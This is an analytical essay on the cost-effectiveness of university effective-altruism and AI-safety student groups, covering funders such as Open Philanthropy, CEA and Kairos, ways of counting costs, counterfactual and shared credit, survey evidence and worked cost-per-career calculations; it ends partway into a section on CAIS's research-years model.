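# Cost-effectiveness of university organizing for effective altruism and AI safety

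## What university groups do, who funds them and what they cost

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. AI safety is the field of technical and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Students at more than a hundred universities run groups devoted to one or the other, and philanthropic funders pay many of their costs. The funders mostly hope that a few members of each group will go on to work full time on problems such as AI risk, pandemics, global poverty or animal welfare, and that some of those people would otherwise have done something else. Judging whether this money is well spent requires knowing what the groups cost, how many careers they changed and what those careers are worth. Published grant totals are a poor guide to the groups'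 cost.

### A year in a student group

The year starts with recruitment. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, a student group at the University of Virginia, invited students to an interest meeting on 26 August 2026, with dinner, and took applications until 6 September for two introductory courses, one on AI safety and one on AI policy. Groups call such a course a "fellowship", though it pays nothing: a handful of students meet over several weeks to discuss set readings. (Confusingly, funders use the same word for their grants to the people who run the groups.)

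After the course, the group tries to keep its keenest members involved. It hosts talks, runs retreats and sends some members to conferences, and its organizers meet members one to one to discuss careers. Pathfinder, a program that supports AI safety groups, will pay for speakers, pizza and computing time.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports EA groups, picked ten universities for extra help, including Harvard, Oxford and Stanford. CEA (2024) set targets for each of those groups for the 2026–27 academic year: at least 50 students finish the introductory course, 15 to 20 attend an EA conference, and at least 8 become highly engaged, meaning they take "significant actions motivated by EA principles". Even for these well-placed groups, the targets amount to only about one highly engaged member for every six people who finish the course. In autumn 2024, almost all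 of the ten had 20 or more sign-ups.

A first-year computer science student might come for a free dinner and then take the course. An organizer meets her for coffee and suggests a research program. In her second year she applies to the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs students with working researchers for a project. Later she attends a short residential workshop for people considering a move into the field, and then applies for jobs. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that runs Pathfinder, SPAR and a series of such workshops, considers the workshops the best way it knows to get people who already know about AI safety to switch to it full time. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people.

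Students usually run these groups. Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, who launched the largest funding program for organizers in 2022, pointed out that the job is demanding for young people, who have to master difficult topics well enough to lead discussions of them, mentor and manage other students, put on large events and handle awkward personal disputes, mostly without a full-time manager and while studying for a degree.

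### Who has paid

Until 2022, CEA ran the main program that paid organizers at leading universities. In roughly the second half of 2021, its team assessed more than 50 funding applications and answered 200 requests for calls. CEA then concluded that it was trying to serve too many kinds of group, and that organizers at these universities benefited more from other organizations' support than from its own. It referred organizers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in this area. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller grantmaker, stopped funding most university groups in August 2022, partly because it was also short of staff. CEA continued to give small grants for group expenses and to help new groups, 56 of which joined its program of mentoring and stipends in 2022.

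Open Philanthropy's program, the University Organizer Fellowship, paid for organizers' time and group expenses. It covered a wider range of groups than CEA's program, including those focused on AI safety, forecasting and rationality as well as EA, but offered no mentoring. It was also more selective than the EA Infrastructure Fund, which had accepted just under 85% of university groups. By the time of the launch announcement, Bergal and Zabel had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers they had evaluated.

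The program lasted about three years. In December 2024 Open Philanthropy (2024) announced that it would hand EA groups back to CEA at the end of the month and stop offering stipends to undergraduates. By then CEA had already taken over paying the only two full-time EA university organizers (CEA, 2024). In 2025 Open Philanthropy closed the rest of the program and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos. Kairos gives a group $500 to start with, then longer-term funding based on a budget that the organizer drafts with a mentor. Groups without a legal entity spend the money through a payment card with a spending limit. Some graduate students can still get a stipend.

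These handovers changed who reviews applications more than who provides the money. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a major funder of both CEA and Kairos.

### The published sums

The largest totals come from Claire Zabel's *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022). They cover every kind of project that brings people into longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future, above all by preventing human extinction. Figures for the groups themselves come from Open Philanthropy's page on its fellowship members, from individual grant pages such as Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact — University Group Support*, and from Kairos. The dates of two grants to organizations that support the groups come from Longterm Wiki, a site that copies the funder's records, in *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support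 (EVF, 2024)* and its entry on Kairos.

| Sum | Date | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $17M, $26M and $60M | 2019, 2020 and 2021 | All of Open Philanthropy's longtermist movement-building commitments | Zabel |
| $5,873,322 | 2022 to April 2024 | Grants to members of the University Organizer Fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
| $250,000 | No date given | Kuhan Jeyapragasan's travel-based support for EA groups at several US universities, including their expenses and organizers' pay | Open Philanthropy |
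| $405,254 | November 2023 | Arcadia Impact: EA and AI safety groups at four London universities, plus a coworking space | Open Philanthropy |
| $322,536 | September 2024 | CEA's Groups team | Longterm Wiki |
| $886,285 | October 2024 | Kairos: advice, workshops, residencies and mentoring for AI safety groups | Longterm Wiki |
| Over $1.4M | By autumn 2025 | Kairos's grants to AI safety groups, in a network of nearly 100 | Kairos |
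| $50M | 2026, for two years | Everything Kairos does | Kairos |

Student groups accounted for a small part of the total in the first row. All the fellowship grants from 2022 to April 2024 come to about a tenth of what Zabel's team committed in 2021 alone. The last row is even easier to misread, because Kairos's $50M also pays for SPAR, workshops, a residency for generalists, an incubator for new organizations, a shared database of job candidates and a staff that grew from three people to twelve during 2026. Dividing $50M by the number of student groups would therefore greatly overstate the cost per group.

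Open Philanthropy's page lists more than a hundred universities and cities, which gives a rough average of a little over $50,000 per place. Kairos's grants average about $14,000 per group. The first figure includes a lot of pay for organizers, the second is mainly for expenses, and the periods differ, so the gap doesn't show that groups became cheaper. The rows also shouldn't be added together, because Kairos may make grants to groups out of money that Open Philanthropy gave it, and the total would then count the same dollars twice.

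### How to count the cost of a group

Under the terms of its fellowship, Open Philanthropy commonly gave groups $2,000 to $40,000 a year for expenses such as food, supplies and retreats. Undergraduate organizers in the United States typically received $21 to $27 an hour, and most grantees worked 15 hours a week or less. At 15 hours a week, that comes to $9,450 to $12,150 over a 30-week academic year. Full-time organizers started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month plus $10,000 a year for health insurance. That totals $76,000 to $94,000 a year, about as much as eight undergraduates working 15 hours a week. An older version of the terms offered undergraduates $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work, scaled down for part-time, so a cost estimate based on one version will not fit the other.

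Support organizations also pay the salaries of people who mentor organizers, write guides, run retreats and read applications. This overhead seldom appears in a group's own budget, and some groups receive much more of the support than others. The head of CEA's university team, commenting on its 2024 plans, guessed that about 20% of the team's time since May had gone to the ten chosen universities and at least 30% to support for groups in general. Each chosen university therefore got about 2% of the team's time. If the general support reached 200 groups, each got about 0.15%, or a thirteenth as much. An evaluator who spreads overhead evenly will make Harvard's group look cheaper than it is and a new group in Nairobi look more expensive than it is.

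Whether to include overhead depends on the decision being made. A funder deciding whether to add one more group needs the marginal cost, meaning the cost of that additional group. For most of its history, Kairos designed its programs to keep marginal cost low, so an extra group added little expense beyond its grant and some of a mentor's time. In 2026, it began hiring a dedicated groups team and looking to fund regional organizers who would each serve several groups. A funder deciding whether to support the whole program for another two years has to count those salaries.

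Unpaid hours are the input that evaluators find easiest to leave out. An organizer who volunteers 10 hours a week could otherwise spend them on a paid job, on getting better grades or in a laboratory. Undergraduates' time is probably worth close to an ordinary student wage. A commenter on CEA's announcement cited a survey in which 56% of full-time UK undergraduates had paid work, at an average of 14.5 hours a week. Another, who ran a group alone, wrote that without a grant she would probably have had to take a job at some point, and that combining work, study and the group did not seem possible. Graduate students' time is likely worth more, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged when it kept stipends for them.

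Cutting a stipend saves the funder money but doesn't reduce the work needed to run the group. If the organizer keeps the same hours, she works more of them unpaid; if she cuts her hours, the group does less. An estimate can count only the funder's spending, provided it is labeled that way. A fuller estimate assigns a dollar value to every hour, paid or unpaid, and leaves out the stipend, which would count the paid hours twice. What the organizer learns from the work offsets some of the cost of her time.

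The costs also have to cover the same programs as the result. The student in the example above went through a group, a research program (SPAR) and a workshop before she got a job. If an evaluator credits the group with her whole career change, the costs should include her share of what SPAR and the workshop spent. Otherwise, the group should get only part of the credit.

### Dollars or hours

In her 2022 update, Zabel put "time-effectiveness" ahead of cost-effectiveness in most cases. After evaluating the same grantees several times, she thought most of what her team wanted to fund would turn out to be worth funding, so more scrutiny would rarely change a decision. Money for longtermist work had also risen steeply, while people able to use it well remained scarce. For new programs, her team began to ask how much good work, adjusted for quality, would come from each hour her team spent instead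 of each dollar.

Zabel's example compared career advice with scholarships. When Open Philanthropy funds 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the money supports full-time advisers, whose time is scarce. A scholarship goes straight to the student and takes little of anyone's time. She expected scholarships to do less good per dollar but thought they could do more per hour of skilled labor.

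Made-up numbers show how the ranking flips. Say a mentoring scheme and a scholarship scheme each produce two career changes. Mentoring uses $20,000 and 400 hours of skilled staff time; scholarships use $100,000 and 100 hours. (The dollar figures leave out pay for those hours.) Per dollar, mentoring wins easily, at $10,000 a career against $50,000. Per hour, scholarships win, at 50 hours a career against 200. To settle it one needs a price for an hour, *v*, so that each scheme has a single total:

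- mentoring: 20,000 + 400*v*
- scholarships: 100,000 + 100*v*

The totals are equal when *v* is about $267, and scholarships are the better buy only when *v* is higher. A salary of $150,000 comes to about $75 an hour, so choosing scholarships assumes that an hour of the right person's time is worth at least three or four times what the employer pays for it. That can be true when good staff are very hard to find, but it is a strong claim that needs a numerical estimate to support it. Zabel conceded that she had no conversion rate she trusted and called her approach a heuristic about which resource mattered more at the time. A few months later, Bergal and Zabel wrote that cost-effectiveness "isn't always the most useful framing", but that they still estimated it for common or large uses of money.

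The heuristic depends on how much money is available. By December 2024 Open Philanthropy described the "free spending" of 2022 as over, but its reasons for giving up EA groups still included the staff effort needed to fund them well and the fact that CEA's staff already knew the organizers. In 2026 money was more plentiful again, and Kairos decided that SPAR should try less hard to limit variable costs such as computing. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* still lists a shortage of grantmakers among its reasons for recommending the job.

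Zabel's argument usually supports spending more freely on groups, but it can also count against them, because some organizers are themselves the scarce labor. A doctoral student in machine learning who runs a group for 10 hours a week over a 30-week year gives up 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks of full-time research. If she takes no stipend, that time doesn't appear in the funder's accounts. At $267 an hour, it is worth about $80,000, twice the top of Open Philanthropy's usual range for a group's annual expenses.

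## Estimating how many careers a group changes

To estimate results, an evaluator can count the former members who now work on AI safety, but some of them would have entered the field without the group, and the count alone doesn't show how many.

### What would have happened anyway

A grant to a student group raises three separate questions, and it is easy to answer one and forget the others. The first is whether the group would have run without the money. The second is whether a member would have changed careers without the group. The third is whether someone equally good would have filled that member's new job anyway.

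If students would have run the group unpaid, the grant at most improved the group. If another funder would have paid, the grant's effect depends on what that funder did with the money it saved. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on how charities should measure their effect, illustrates this with malaria nets. A charity puts $1M into handing out nets, and Britain's aid department, which would otherwise have put in $500,000, spends that money elsewhere. The charity's effect is $1M of nets, minus $500,000 of nets, plus whatever good the department's money does elsewhere. Until 2022 three funders were paying for EA student groups, so the same subtraction applied to each funder's grants.

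Whether a member would have changed career anyway is harder to establish, because the best evidence is the member's own account. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) collects such accounts from people now in the field. Adam Kaufman, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought that without Harvard's AI safety group he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do". Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reported taking AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner because of being around people in Oxford who already thought about it. If the group only speeds up a change, it adds the months gained, not a whole career. For someone who will work in the field for 20 years, six months is a fortieth of the total, unless starting early gives them an opportunity that would no longer have been available later.

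The estimate also depends on who would otherwise have taken the job. If an organization hires a group's former member ahead of a candidate who is almost as good, it gains only the difference between them. The field also gains whatever the runner-up does instead, which may be another safety job or a return to ordinary software work. Founders are harder to replace. No one else was waiting to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs it, told Bergal that it "definitely wouldn't exist" without MATS, a research training program.

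Suppose four former members of a group take safety jobs. A funder guesses that 35% of the group's value would have appeared without the grant, that each member had a 50% chance of making the change anyway, and that the next candidate would have done 60% as much good in the job. (All three figures are invented.) The grant's share is then

4 × 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52 careers

before any credit for what the runners-up do instead. Reporting four would overstate the result almost eightfold. The multiplication also assumes that the answers are unrelated, and they probably aren't: students keen enough to run a group without pay are the likeliest to have found the field without one.

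### Counting the same person twice

Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal about several influences on his career. A summer camp gave him ties to the community at 17 or 18. At Cambridge he made friends through the EA group, but still expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to stop demanding certainty and introduced him to people in the field, and after three internships he took a job at Anthropic. The camp, the group and 80,000 Hours could each plausibly claim credit for his career, so an evaluator who added up their annual reports might count him three times.

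*Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018) gives an example of several organizations claiming credit for the same donation. Four organizations each spend $500 on the same person, who then donates $1,000. Each reports that it raised $2 for every $1 it spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

If the donation needed all four organizations, each can correctly claim to have made a $1,000 difference, given that the others acted. But the four differences shouldn't be added together, because removing all four organizations would still lose only $1,000. The right comparison depends on what the donor controls. If three of the organizations will carry on regardless, giving $500 to the fourth produces $1,000. A donor who pays for all four should compare the $1,000 raised with the $2,000 spent.

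Coefficient Giving is close to that last position. Its grantees include university groups, CEA (which runs conferences) and 80,000 Hours, so it can't safely judge each one while ignoring the cost of the others. It should also estimate their combined cost per career changed.

One remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. If a group, a conference and an adviser were all essential, each gets a third of the credit for the person. The comments on *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* contain one counterexample to splitting credit and another to giving each party full credit. If credit is split, someone who could complete a $1 billion project for $2, but would receive only a billionth of the credit, would refuse to pay. In the other example, two donors with $1,000 each can jointly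 fund a project worth 15 units of good, or separately fund two projects worth 10 each. If each claims the full 15, both choose the joint project and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Split credit therefore works well for adding up the impact that different groups report, but a funder choosing a grant still has to consider what everyone else will do.

In practice, organizations often discount the credit they claim for a career change. A commenter from 80,000 Hours wrote that the organization rarely claimed more than 30% of the credit, and usually modeled its effect as making the change happen six months to four years earlier than it otherwise would have. Discounting makes it less likely that several groups will together claim more than 100% of the credit for the same change, though the 30% figure is still a judgment.

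### Asking people what influenced them

Much of the published evidence comes from two surveys by Open Philanthropy, the main funder. For the 2020 survey, it invited 242 people who did longtermist work or seemed likely to. The 217 who answered were each paid $200 for roughly three hours. Advisers had recommended people whose careers looked especially valuable, and some of those advisers worked at organizations the survey asked about.

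Respondents said how much each of 34 organizations, writings and meeting places had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy gave 1 impact point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and subtracted the same amounts for hindrance. A weighted version counted a respondent more heavily if advisers expected more good from that person's career. Open Philanthropy then scored individual groups in much the same way. Respondents named 66 of them, and the points were heavily concentrated:

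| Groups | Share of all groups' points, unweighted | Share of all groups' points, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 64% | 76% |
| The ten highest-scoring groups of any kind | 63% | 73% |
| Groups at 15 top-ranked universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

The rows overlap, and the percentages are shares of the impact credited to groups. According to Eli Rose, who wrote up the survey, groups and discussion forums together accounted for only 10–20% of the reported impact across the 34 influences.

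The wording of the question also mattered a lot. By weighted scores, local and student groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when people listed influences from memory, but fourth or seventh when they worked from a prepared list. Open Philanthropy looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves by leaving an influence out of their top factors and later ranking it above one they had included.

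In the 2023 survey, Bergal's team asked 329 people to name their four most important influences, without giving them a list to choose from. Bergal reports that 25% named a university group, 20% 80,000 Hours, and 12% an EA Global or EAGx conference. She warns that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organizations being assessed, and that respondents may have been thinking of the funder's grantees because the funder was asking. Most of the effects date from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through EA than do now.

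Eighty-two people naming a group is decent evidence that groups are a common route into the field, and very likely some of them needed that route. But the 25% can't be turned into a number of careers changed. If 25% of equally able students who went into banking had also been active in a group, membership would not predict who enters the field, yet the survey results would be the same because the bankers weren't surveyed. Rose similarly notes that the 2020 survey mostly recorded success stories, so it missed people who set out toward this work and gave up, or whom a group put off. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the later survey to argue that AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruitment and training. That may well be true, but the survey can't establish it because it covered only people who stayed.

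Some respondents were also rating their own work. Open Philanthropy noted that a fair number had founded or run the groups they credited. Someone who starts a group usually cares about the subject already, so crediting the group overstates its influence. But running a group can itself change a career. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, ranked the University of Queensland's EA group first among his influences, partly because helping to run it taught him project management. A funder should count that benefit, but shouldn't expect ordinary members to get it.

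### Kairos's count of 80

Kairos counted career outcomes rather than relying on people's memories. In 2026, it used an AI agent to look for people from all its past program records who were now working full time in AI safety, then checked each match by hand. It found about 80 at organizations it considers properly focused on AI safety or policy, and calls this figure conservative.

This method doesn't depend on who answers a survey, and it counts jobs instead of feelings, but it doesn't show who would have got a job anyway. Kairos thinks a large fraction of the outcomes are mainly due to its work, because its programs reach people early, many of the 80 had dealt with no other AI safety program, and surveys before and after its programs support this. Double counting is less likely when someone has been through no other program, but that is weaker evidence that the person needed Kairos, since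 a motivated student might have found another program or simply applied for jobs. Outside interest was also rising quickly. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants said recent AI news had drawn them in.

The figure of 80 covers all of Kairos's programs, not just its work with student groups, and includes SPAR, which now takes hundreds of people a round. Pathfinder works directly with organizers, so an ordinary member who went from a group's reading course straight into a job may not appear in Kairos's records. The figure could be too high for groups, because it includes SPAR's graduates, or too low, because it may miss ordinary members.

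### Discounting what people report

CEA has tried more explicitly to correct for what would have happened anyway. It compared five EAGx conferences, which local organizers run with its support, with seven smaller retreats, all from the second half of 2022. It asked the organizers what they would have done without its money, where else they would have applied for funding and how likely they would have been to apply. It used their answers to estimate by eye that 16% of the conferences' value and 35% of the retreats' value would have occurred anyway.

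It made a second correction for each attendee. About 500 people described what they had gained from an event, and a CEA staff member scored their answers: 50 for starting a project, 20 for a job, internship or full-time grant, down to 1 for meeting someone inspiring. He then reduced each score by the attendee's estimate of the chance that the outcome would have happened without the event. For example, if someone got a job after a retreat and thought there was a 50% chance they would have got it anyway, the score falls from 20 to 10, and the 35% correction for the retreat reduces it to 6.5.

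CEA's best guess was that the conferences were 1.8 times as cost-effective as the retreats, mainly because they cost about $880 per person, compared with $1,573. The ratio would have been 1.5 if every event had been equally likely to happen without CEA. So the result depends noticeably on a judgment about what organizers would have done without CEA, and CEA suspected that organizers of both kinds of event had overlooked other funders. Its plausible range for the ratio was 0.7 to 3.

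Student groups could easily copy this method, and it is much better than giving each event full credit. But the people who praise an event also estimate how much to discount its effect, and an attendee who is grateful for a job may be a poor judge of whether she would have found one alone. The three best stories from each event also supplied 20–55% of its reported value, so one missing reply can change the result.

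### Harvard and everywhere else

The concentration in four universities seems like a reason to fund those groups and few others. In the 2020 survey, the ten highest-scoring groups averaged 6.3% of the unweighted points each, while the other 56 averaged about 0.7%. The lower average excludes groups that nobody named, so a typical group probably scored even lower.

Part of the gap comes from the groups' ages. Open Philanthropy pointed out that the EA groups at those four universities had existed for much longer than some of their rivals, which began in 2016 or later. The weights may have widened the gap, because people who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights. Differences between the universities' students also matter. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, found that MIT undergraduates were about twice as likely as Oxford or Cambridge undergraduates to end up among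 the respondents. Yale's rate was similar to MIT's, while Harvard's and Stanford's were similar to Oxford's. So the four universities with the strongest sets of groups did not send unusually large shares of their undergraduates into this pool, though one might expect them to if groups made most of the difference. However, the numbers are small (7% of respondents, or about 15 people, had been MIT undergraduates), and MIT trains many of the technical people the field wants.

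The Harvard average is too optimistic a forecast for a new group elsewhere. It is also the wrong figure for a funder choosing between a first group at, say, Duke and a further $14,000 for Harvard, where students already have several ways to hear about AI risk. Rose took the uneven results as a sign that much more impact might be possible at places like Princeton and MIT.

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, relies on a wider version of that idea. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, count AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. Even within the top 30, some 200,000 students attend a university without one. They think these universities already have capable founders, but that some don't know about Pathfinder, some have never considered starting a group, and others are put off by the hours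 and by having to become "the AI safety person" on campus. The initiative looks for potential founders online and through referrals, helps them prepare an application to Pathfinder, and may spend some time helping to organize promising groups.

This is a reasonable bet. The 63 universities without a group are evidence that there is room to expand, but not that new groups would do well. Until now, founders had to discover the field, find funding and volunteer without being asked, which selected for determination. Students who need persuading may run weaker groups or leave nobody to take over when they graduate. The initiative's first few cohorts should give some idea of how well these groups do.

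### Studies that would do better

The cheapest improvement would be to track rejected applicants. SPAR turns away thousands of applicants a round, and those just below the cutoff should resemble those just above it. Kairos could run the same agent search on both groups and compare how many now have safety jobs. Some rejected applicants will have joined a similar program, so the comparison would measure SPAR's value over the alternatives, which is what its funders want to know. At least one EA training program has surveyed its best rejected applicants, but fewer than half replied, a problem that using public job records would largely avoid.

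The same approach could test whether groups need grants. By the time Open Philanthropy announced its fellowship, it had evaluated but not offered funding to 31 organizers, and somebody could look up what happened to their groups.

Random assignment is better when applicants will tolerate it. The nearest test so far is *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*, by the charity Animal Advocacy Careers. The charity invited a random half of 134 applicants to a career call, and a random half of 321 applicants to a nine-week online course similar to a student group's introductory course. Six months later, invited applicants in both studies mostly had better results than rejected ones, including on measures of career plans. But more of the rejected applicants had dropped out of the survey, and when the research organization Rethink Priorities reanalyzed the data, none of the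 differences was statistically significant.

Small samples are a common problem. *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* compared people who went to an Australian conference in 2023 with people who didn't, before the event and six months later, and found no significant effect on behavior or attitudes. With about 40 attendees and 40 non-attendees, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size that appeared in its data. It would have needed about 200 of each for an 80% chance. CEA replied that most of a conference's value probably comes from a few attendees who find a job or a collaborator, which a survey of average behavior would miss.

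With student groups, a funder can avoid some of these problems by randomizing universities instead of people. Chin and Rodskog list 36 priority universities and colleges. They could choose 18 at random to search for founders this year, search the other 18 next year, and compare how many students from each set enter the field. Nobody would be refused permanently, which answers part of the objection to turning people away at random.

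Whether the comparison would work depends on how large a group's effect is. Suppose each campus produces one new AI safety worker every two years without a group, and a group adds one a year. After a year, the 18 early campuses should have about 27 new workers and the others 9, a gap that chance would rarely produce. If a group adds only one every five years, the expected totals are about 13 and 9, and chance could easily hide the difference. The funder would then have to stagger the launches over several years, or count earlier steps such as research placements. It would also need to wait for students to find jobs, although Kairos now thinks its most promising participants do so within months.

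No one appears to have published a study that randomized or staggered the launch of student groups. CEA chose the ten universities in its pilot of closer support, and they include Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, so comparing them with other universities would mostly measure existing differences between the universities.

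## Calculating cost per career change and per research year

CEA and Open Philanthropy have published what they spent on university groups and some of what the groups' members went on to do, but not a cost per engaged member or per career change. The fellowship grants on Open Philanthropy's list total $5.87M, but the list doesn't include a count of career changes. CEA decided in 2018 to judge its grants to local groups mainly by their effect on members' careers. By 2022, CEA staff were comparing programs by the number of highly engaged members per full-time employee, which accounts for staff time instead of dollars spent.

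Lewars (2022), in *FTX/CEA*, called on CEA and the cryptocurrency company FTX, then a major donor, to publish the rough calculations behind their spending. Jessica McCurdy of CEA replied that her team handled too many small grants to publish a calculation for each. A commenter on *Red Teaming CEA's Community Building Work* complained that CEA had repeatedly delayed promised public evaluations, including an evaluation of its community building grants.

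The main funder makes this kind of comparison internally. In Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), staff of a separate fund explain that they judged some career programs by career transitions per unit of budget and compared the result with a minimum standard. They published an estimate of $5,500 of social benefit per dollar across most of their grants, but did not publish the cost per transition or the standard.

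### The formula

The basic calculation is short:

cost per career change = total cost ÷ (number of careers × counterfactual share)

The counterfactual share is the fraction of those careers left after the previous section's three discounts, for the grant, the member and the job.

A hypothetical group spends $20,000 in a year on food, retreats and books, and pays its organizers $24 an hour for 600 hours, for a total of $34,400. Four of that year's members later enter the field. If the group gets half the credit for those four career changes, each career change attributable to it cost $17,200. If it gets only a tenth of the credit, each cost $86,000.

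| | Counterfactual share 50% | Counterfactual share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Funder pays organizers ($34,400) | $17,200 | $86,000 |
| Organizers work unpaid ($20,000) | $10,000 | $50,000 |

Removing the stipend cuts the funder's cost by 42%, while lowering the counterfactual share from 50% to 10% multiplies the cost per counterfactual career change by five. Reducing the hourly rate from $24 to $21 saves only $1,800, or about 5%. Estimating the counterfactual share is therefore a better use of a funder's time than redesigning the pay scale.

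Chance also affects the result. If groups like this one average four careers a year, a group will have two or fewer in about one year out of four and six or more in about one year out of five by chance alone. At a 50% share, the group would seem to cost $34,400 per career in a year with two careers and under $11,500 in a year with six. The formula is informative only when an evaluator pools many groups or several years.

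### What a research camp cost per new researcher

The closest published calculation based on tracking actual participants is for AI Safety Camp, which places people already interested in the field in short, mentored research projects. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, looked up 101 participants from three online camps. Twenty-one had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp project. Holton and Yagudin then excluded those with earlier research experience in related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

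They settled on a conversion rate of 5–10%. With about 100 participants a year and a proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. For comparison, they found that grants for a year of AI safety training averaged $53,000.

Only 24 of 249 past participants replied to their survey, and four of them called the camp pivotal. If nobody else changed course, the rate is 1.6% and the cost per researcher rises to between about $37,000 and $187,000. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since it counts everyone who didn't reply as a failure. But the camp's organizers commissioned the study, and Yagudin had attended the camp, so the low end of the main range deserves some suspicion.

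A student group is unlikely to match these numbers. The camp takes people who already care about AI safety, and some of them may have first spent a year in a university group paid for by another funder. A "new researcher" here also needs only one publication, which is a lower bar than a full-time job. But the method is easy to copy, because a group can keep a list of everyone who finishes its course and look them up three years later.

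### CEA's case for full-time organizers

CEA made a much bolder estimate when it recruited for its Campus Specialist program, which was to put full-time organizers at leading universities. It told applicants that the best of them would help create around ten people a year in highly impactful roles, worth tens of millions of dollars, though it warned that allowing for counterfactuals would reduce the impact several-fold.

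The footnotes to CEA's announcement give the inputs: ten people, 40-year careers, $2M of extra value per person per year, and a 20% discount rate. If each year's work is worth 20% less than the year before, starting next year, one person's career is worth

$2M × (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁴⁰) ≈ $8M

today, and ten people are worth $80M. CEA acknowledged that the true number was lower. It also put the current output of top campuses at eight to ten people a year, before any counterfactual adjustment.

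Corrections reduce the estimate sharply. If "several-fold" means four, $80M becomes $20M. If the delay CEA mentioned before people do their best work is five years, the 20% discount rate reduces the figure to about $6.6M. The biggest problem is the $2M figure, which CEA took from a rough 80,000 Hours estimate for people in some of the most impactful jobs but applied to every highly engaged member, including students who have only made serious career plans. If one in ten reaches such a job and the others add little, the specialist's year is worth about $660,000.

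That is still a good return on one salary. CEA offered American specialists with no experience $66,900 to $80,000, so even if benefits, events and management doubled the cost, the program would return about four times what it spent. But staff said CEA would fund a campus at $3M a year if the specialist had a good use for the money. On the same assumptions, a campus with that budget would need to produce about 45 highly engaged people a year to break even, not ten. The argument supports hiring a capable organizer but not, for the most part, funding a multimillion-dollar campus center. CEA discontinued the program in 2022, before it could test the larger version.

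### Is $750,000 per career a bargain?

In a reply to Lewars, Thomas Kwa made the clearest attempt to set an upper limit on what a career change should cost. Kwa supposed that $5,000 of group dinners had a 2% chance of causing one extra career change, or $250,000 per change. Splitting the credit equally between CEA, the organizers and the student tripled the cost to $750,000, which Kwa still called "clearly good" at top universities. Kwa valued the average recruit from such a university at more than $750,000 a year, enough to recover the cost in under three years even allowing for time to graduate.

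Kwa thought real dinners did much better than a 2% chance of one career change per $5,000, and they would have to be very ineffective to do worse. At $15 a head, $5,000 buys about 330 meals, so a 2% chance means serving more than 16,000 meals for each career changed.

The limit depends almost entirely on what a recruit is worth, and others in the same thread estimated that value very differently. Peter Wildeford, a researcher who also worked on grants for the EA Infrastructure Fund, estimated $126,000 over a lifetime, based on typical donations by people who pledge to give. Wildeford expected the true average to be higher, because a few people do far more than the rest, and described the inputs as mostly made up. Another commenter assumed that a recruit would give away $10,000 a year for 40 years, or $400,000. Both estimates are below $750,000, so that would be too much to pay per recruit.

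A commenter using the name Fermi–Dirac Distribution raised a different objection, that what something is worth is only the most a buyer should pay for it. If a recruit is worth $1M but a funder could find one for $100,000, then $1M spent on one recruit could have found ten. The commenter cited reports that American employers spend about $5,000 on an average hire and $15,000 on an executive. Ten executive hires over a career would cost $150,000, or about $180,000 after inflation, well below Kwa's limit.

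Kwa replied that funders can't buy unlimited talent at a single price. A funder takes the cheapest opportunities first and stops when the next career would cost more than it is worth, so the average cost would be much lower than $750,000. Kwa agreed that nobody should give a group $100,000 for dinners that would work just as well for $5,000.

This is right, but a funder needs the marginal cost to apply it, and reported results usually give an average. Suppose a group expects to cause 0.20 career changes on a $5,000 budget and 0.22 on $25,000. At the higher budget, the average is about $114,000 per career change, well under the limit. But the extra $20,000 adds only 0.02 career changes, a marginal cost of $1 million per career change, so the funder should refuse the increase.

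Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also estimated that past spending on building the EA movement had returned about 60 times its cost. He expected the average return to stay positive even if funders spent ten times as much. The average would still be about six times the cost if the extra money achieved nothing, so almost any expansion of a successful program could meet this standard.

### The Center for AI Safety's model

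Counting careers gives a brilliant researcher and a mediocre one equal weight. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and trains people for the field, tried to account for such differences in a 2023 model of several student programs. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures results in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

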